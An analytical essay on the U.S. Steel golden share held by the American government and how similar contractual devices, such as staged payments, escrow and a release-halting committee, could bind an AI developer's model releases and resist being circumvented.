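The American government obtained its first golden share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for about $14 billion. President Biden had blocked the sale that January after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign takeovers for security risks. President Trump allowed it after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a single share of Class G preferred stock.

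That share pays no dividends, but its holder appoints one director. Nippon had promised to invest $11 billion by 2028, and according to Manufacturing Dive, U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to cut that investment, change its name or headquarters, move jobs abroad or buy American competitors. Some plant closures also require consent.

#### How the terms survive closing

According to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*, the charter declares any of these acts "null and void ab initio", meaning from the beginning, if the company goes ahead without consent. If the company merged without consent, the government could argue that there was nothing to unwind because the merger had never legally happened. The clause is less useful against physical acts such as closing a plant, because a ruling that the closure was void would not restart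 the furnace.

Trump's approval of the sale also remains conditional. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* keeps the sale prohibited unless the companies sign the agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". If Nippon broke the agreement, the government could argue that it no longer had permission to own U.S. Steel. CFIUS has previously forced sales after deals closed. It made the Chinese company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr in 2020, four years after Kunlun first bought control.

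An attorney general could copy this wording and agree not to object to a restructuring for only as long as the developer keeps its promises. The threat of an objection would be strongest in the first months, before investors and employees had relied on the new structure.

Nippon wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years, The Daily Upside reported, but Trump's officials insisted on making them permanent. Even so, The Deep Dive notes that the charter's limits on closing plants expire on specified dates. An investor copying the arrangement should check whether each protection lasts as long as the share does.

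#### Whether the government has used it

In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would shut its Granite City plant in Illinois, which employed about 800 people. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article, reports that the Trump administration vetoed the closure and that the company complied. U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, denied that Trump had vetoed it and said the company had recently restarted a blast furnace there because demand had risen, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*.

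About a year after the deal closed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used its golden share "a little bit" and described informal conversations with the company (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). These accounts may be compatible, because a company that expects a veto will often back down before anybody signs one. The Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) notes that the security agreement is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether that happened here.

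The golden share may not deserve all the credit either. Burritt called Trump's steel tariffs a "game changer" for the company, so he had good reason to keep the president happy even without it. An investor or a state attorney general who obtained the same vetoes over an AI developer would have no comparable benefit to offer.

#### Ways round the share

A company can often do much the same harm with an act that the conditions don't list. According to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), the United Steelworkers union feared that Nippon would move work to nonunion plants, and the golden share doesn't prevent that if the plants are in America.

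A veto also can't make a company spend money it doesn't have. Bauerle Danzman thinks the government would struggle to make Nippon invest what it promised if the steel market weakened. A bankruptcy court might remove the vetoes, as one did with the conditions on the Verity hospitals.

Who holds the veto powers may be the larger problem. PublicSource reported that they belong to Trump, or someone he chooses, while he is president, and then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the powers to a Commerce Department official and made a lawyer from the same department a director. A commentary in The Dispatch argues that a government can threaten to veto one decision to influence another that the share doesn't cover. An official with a veto over risky AI releases might likewise allow one in exchange for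 a new data center.

### Protecting a committee that can halt releases

Suppose a developer gives an independent committee the power to halt a model's release, and the investor with the $5 billion wants that power to last ten years. The table shows how each device could help.

| Device | Term protecting the committee | How the developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged payment | Each payment falls due only after the committee's chair certifies that the developer obeyed every halt | Wait for the last payment, or find another investor |
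| Votes after a breach | One release against a halt lets the investor elect two more directors | Call the new model an update |
| Redemption | The investor can demand its money back after such a release | Spend the cash first |
| Outside consent | A nonprofit must approve changes to the committee's powers, budget or membership | Win over the nonprofit |
| Advance notice | The committee and the nonprofit hear of every release 30 days ahead | Send so many notices that nobody reads them properly |
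| Golden share | The nonprofit can veto a merger or a sale of the models | License the models instead of selling them |

With the chair's certificate, the investor no longer has to discover the breach by itself. If the certificate raises the chance of enforcement from 30% to 90%, the threat to withhold $5 billion deters breaches worth up to $225 million instead of $75 million. That isn't enough to stop a developer that would gain $400 million by skipping a delay. If the developer also put $200 million in escrow, to be lost if it ignores a halt, its total loss would be $450 million. At a 90% chance of enforcement, the expected loss would be $405 million, just enough to deter the breach. It would not deter a developer that expected to earn $600 million from an early release.

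Penalties also come too late once people have downloaded a model, because the developer can't recall those copies the way it can switch off a model on its own servers. The committee therefore needs some control over the release. For example, the developer's cloud provider could promise the committee not to offer a new model to customers until it receives the committee's signed approval. To break its own promise, the developer would then need the provider's help or enough computing capacity elsewhere. A provider that owned shares in the developer might help, so the provider's promise should carry a separate penalty.

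The easiest way to defeat the committee is to change who sits on it. A developer that replaced two strict members with two lenient ones would never have to defy a halt, so the nonprofit's consent has to cover appointments and dismissals. The committee should also have a budget that management can't cut in the year after a halt.

### Rigid terms and review clauses

Measures that stop a developer from weakening a good condition also make it harder to correct a bad one. For example, a promise that protects current jobs can make a business less able to pay for them later. The Congressional Research Service warns that Nippon's plans to maintain or restart old mills may affect U.S. Steel's ability to adopt new technology there. Labor experts told Bloomberg Law, whose article Portside republished, that federal review of investment decisions could make the company more hesitant to agree to higher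 wages.

An AI developer's condition could go wrong in similar ways. The committee might have to spend 30 days reviewing an update that fixes a security flaw, while criminals exploit the old version. The committee's power might also cover only releases and miss accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. If the clause were very hard to amend, the developer could refuse to extend it to testing and point out that it was complying with the existing terms.

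The Harvard Law Review article argues that golden shares adapt to change better than fixed rules, because a company can try to persuade the holder not to use a veto. That is true if the holder is sensible, but a company can also use those conversations to wear down a tired or friendly holder, and the public may never hear what they agreed.

A review clause lets the parties correct mistakes without making it easy for the developer to escape the conditions. Every two years, an outside reviewer would publish a report on whether the committee's powers still fit the risks, and the developer, the investor and the nonprofit could each propose changes. If they couldn't agree, the existing terms would continue. By contrast, under Nippon's proposal for U.S. Steel, the government would have lost its powers after three or four years unless it could win them again, and by then it could no longer have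 blocked the merger.

Continuing the old terms gives the nonprofit a strong position, which it might use to block even a sensible change. The parties could send a deadlock to an arbitrator, who would have to choose whichever side's draft better served the purpose written into the clause. This would give both sides a reason to propose something moderate. In emergencies such as the security flaw, the committee could waive the waiting period for a single update and publish its reasons within a week.

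The timing of a review also matters, because a developer that is about to raise money or list its shares can claim that the deal will collapse unless the other parties loosen the condition. For the six months before a large funding round or a listing, the clause should therefore bar changes that weaken the committee but allow changes that strengthen it.
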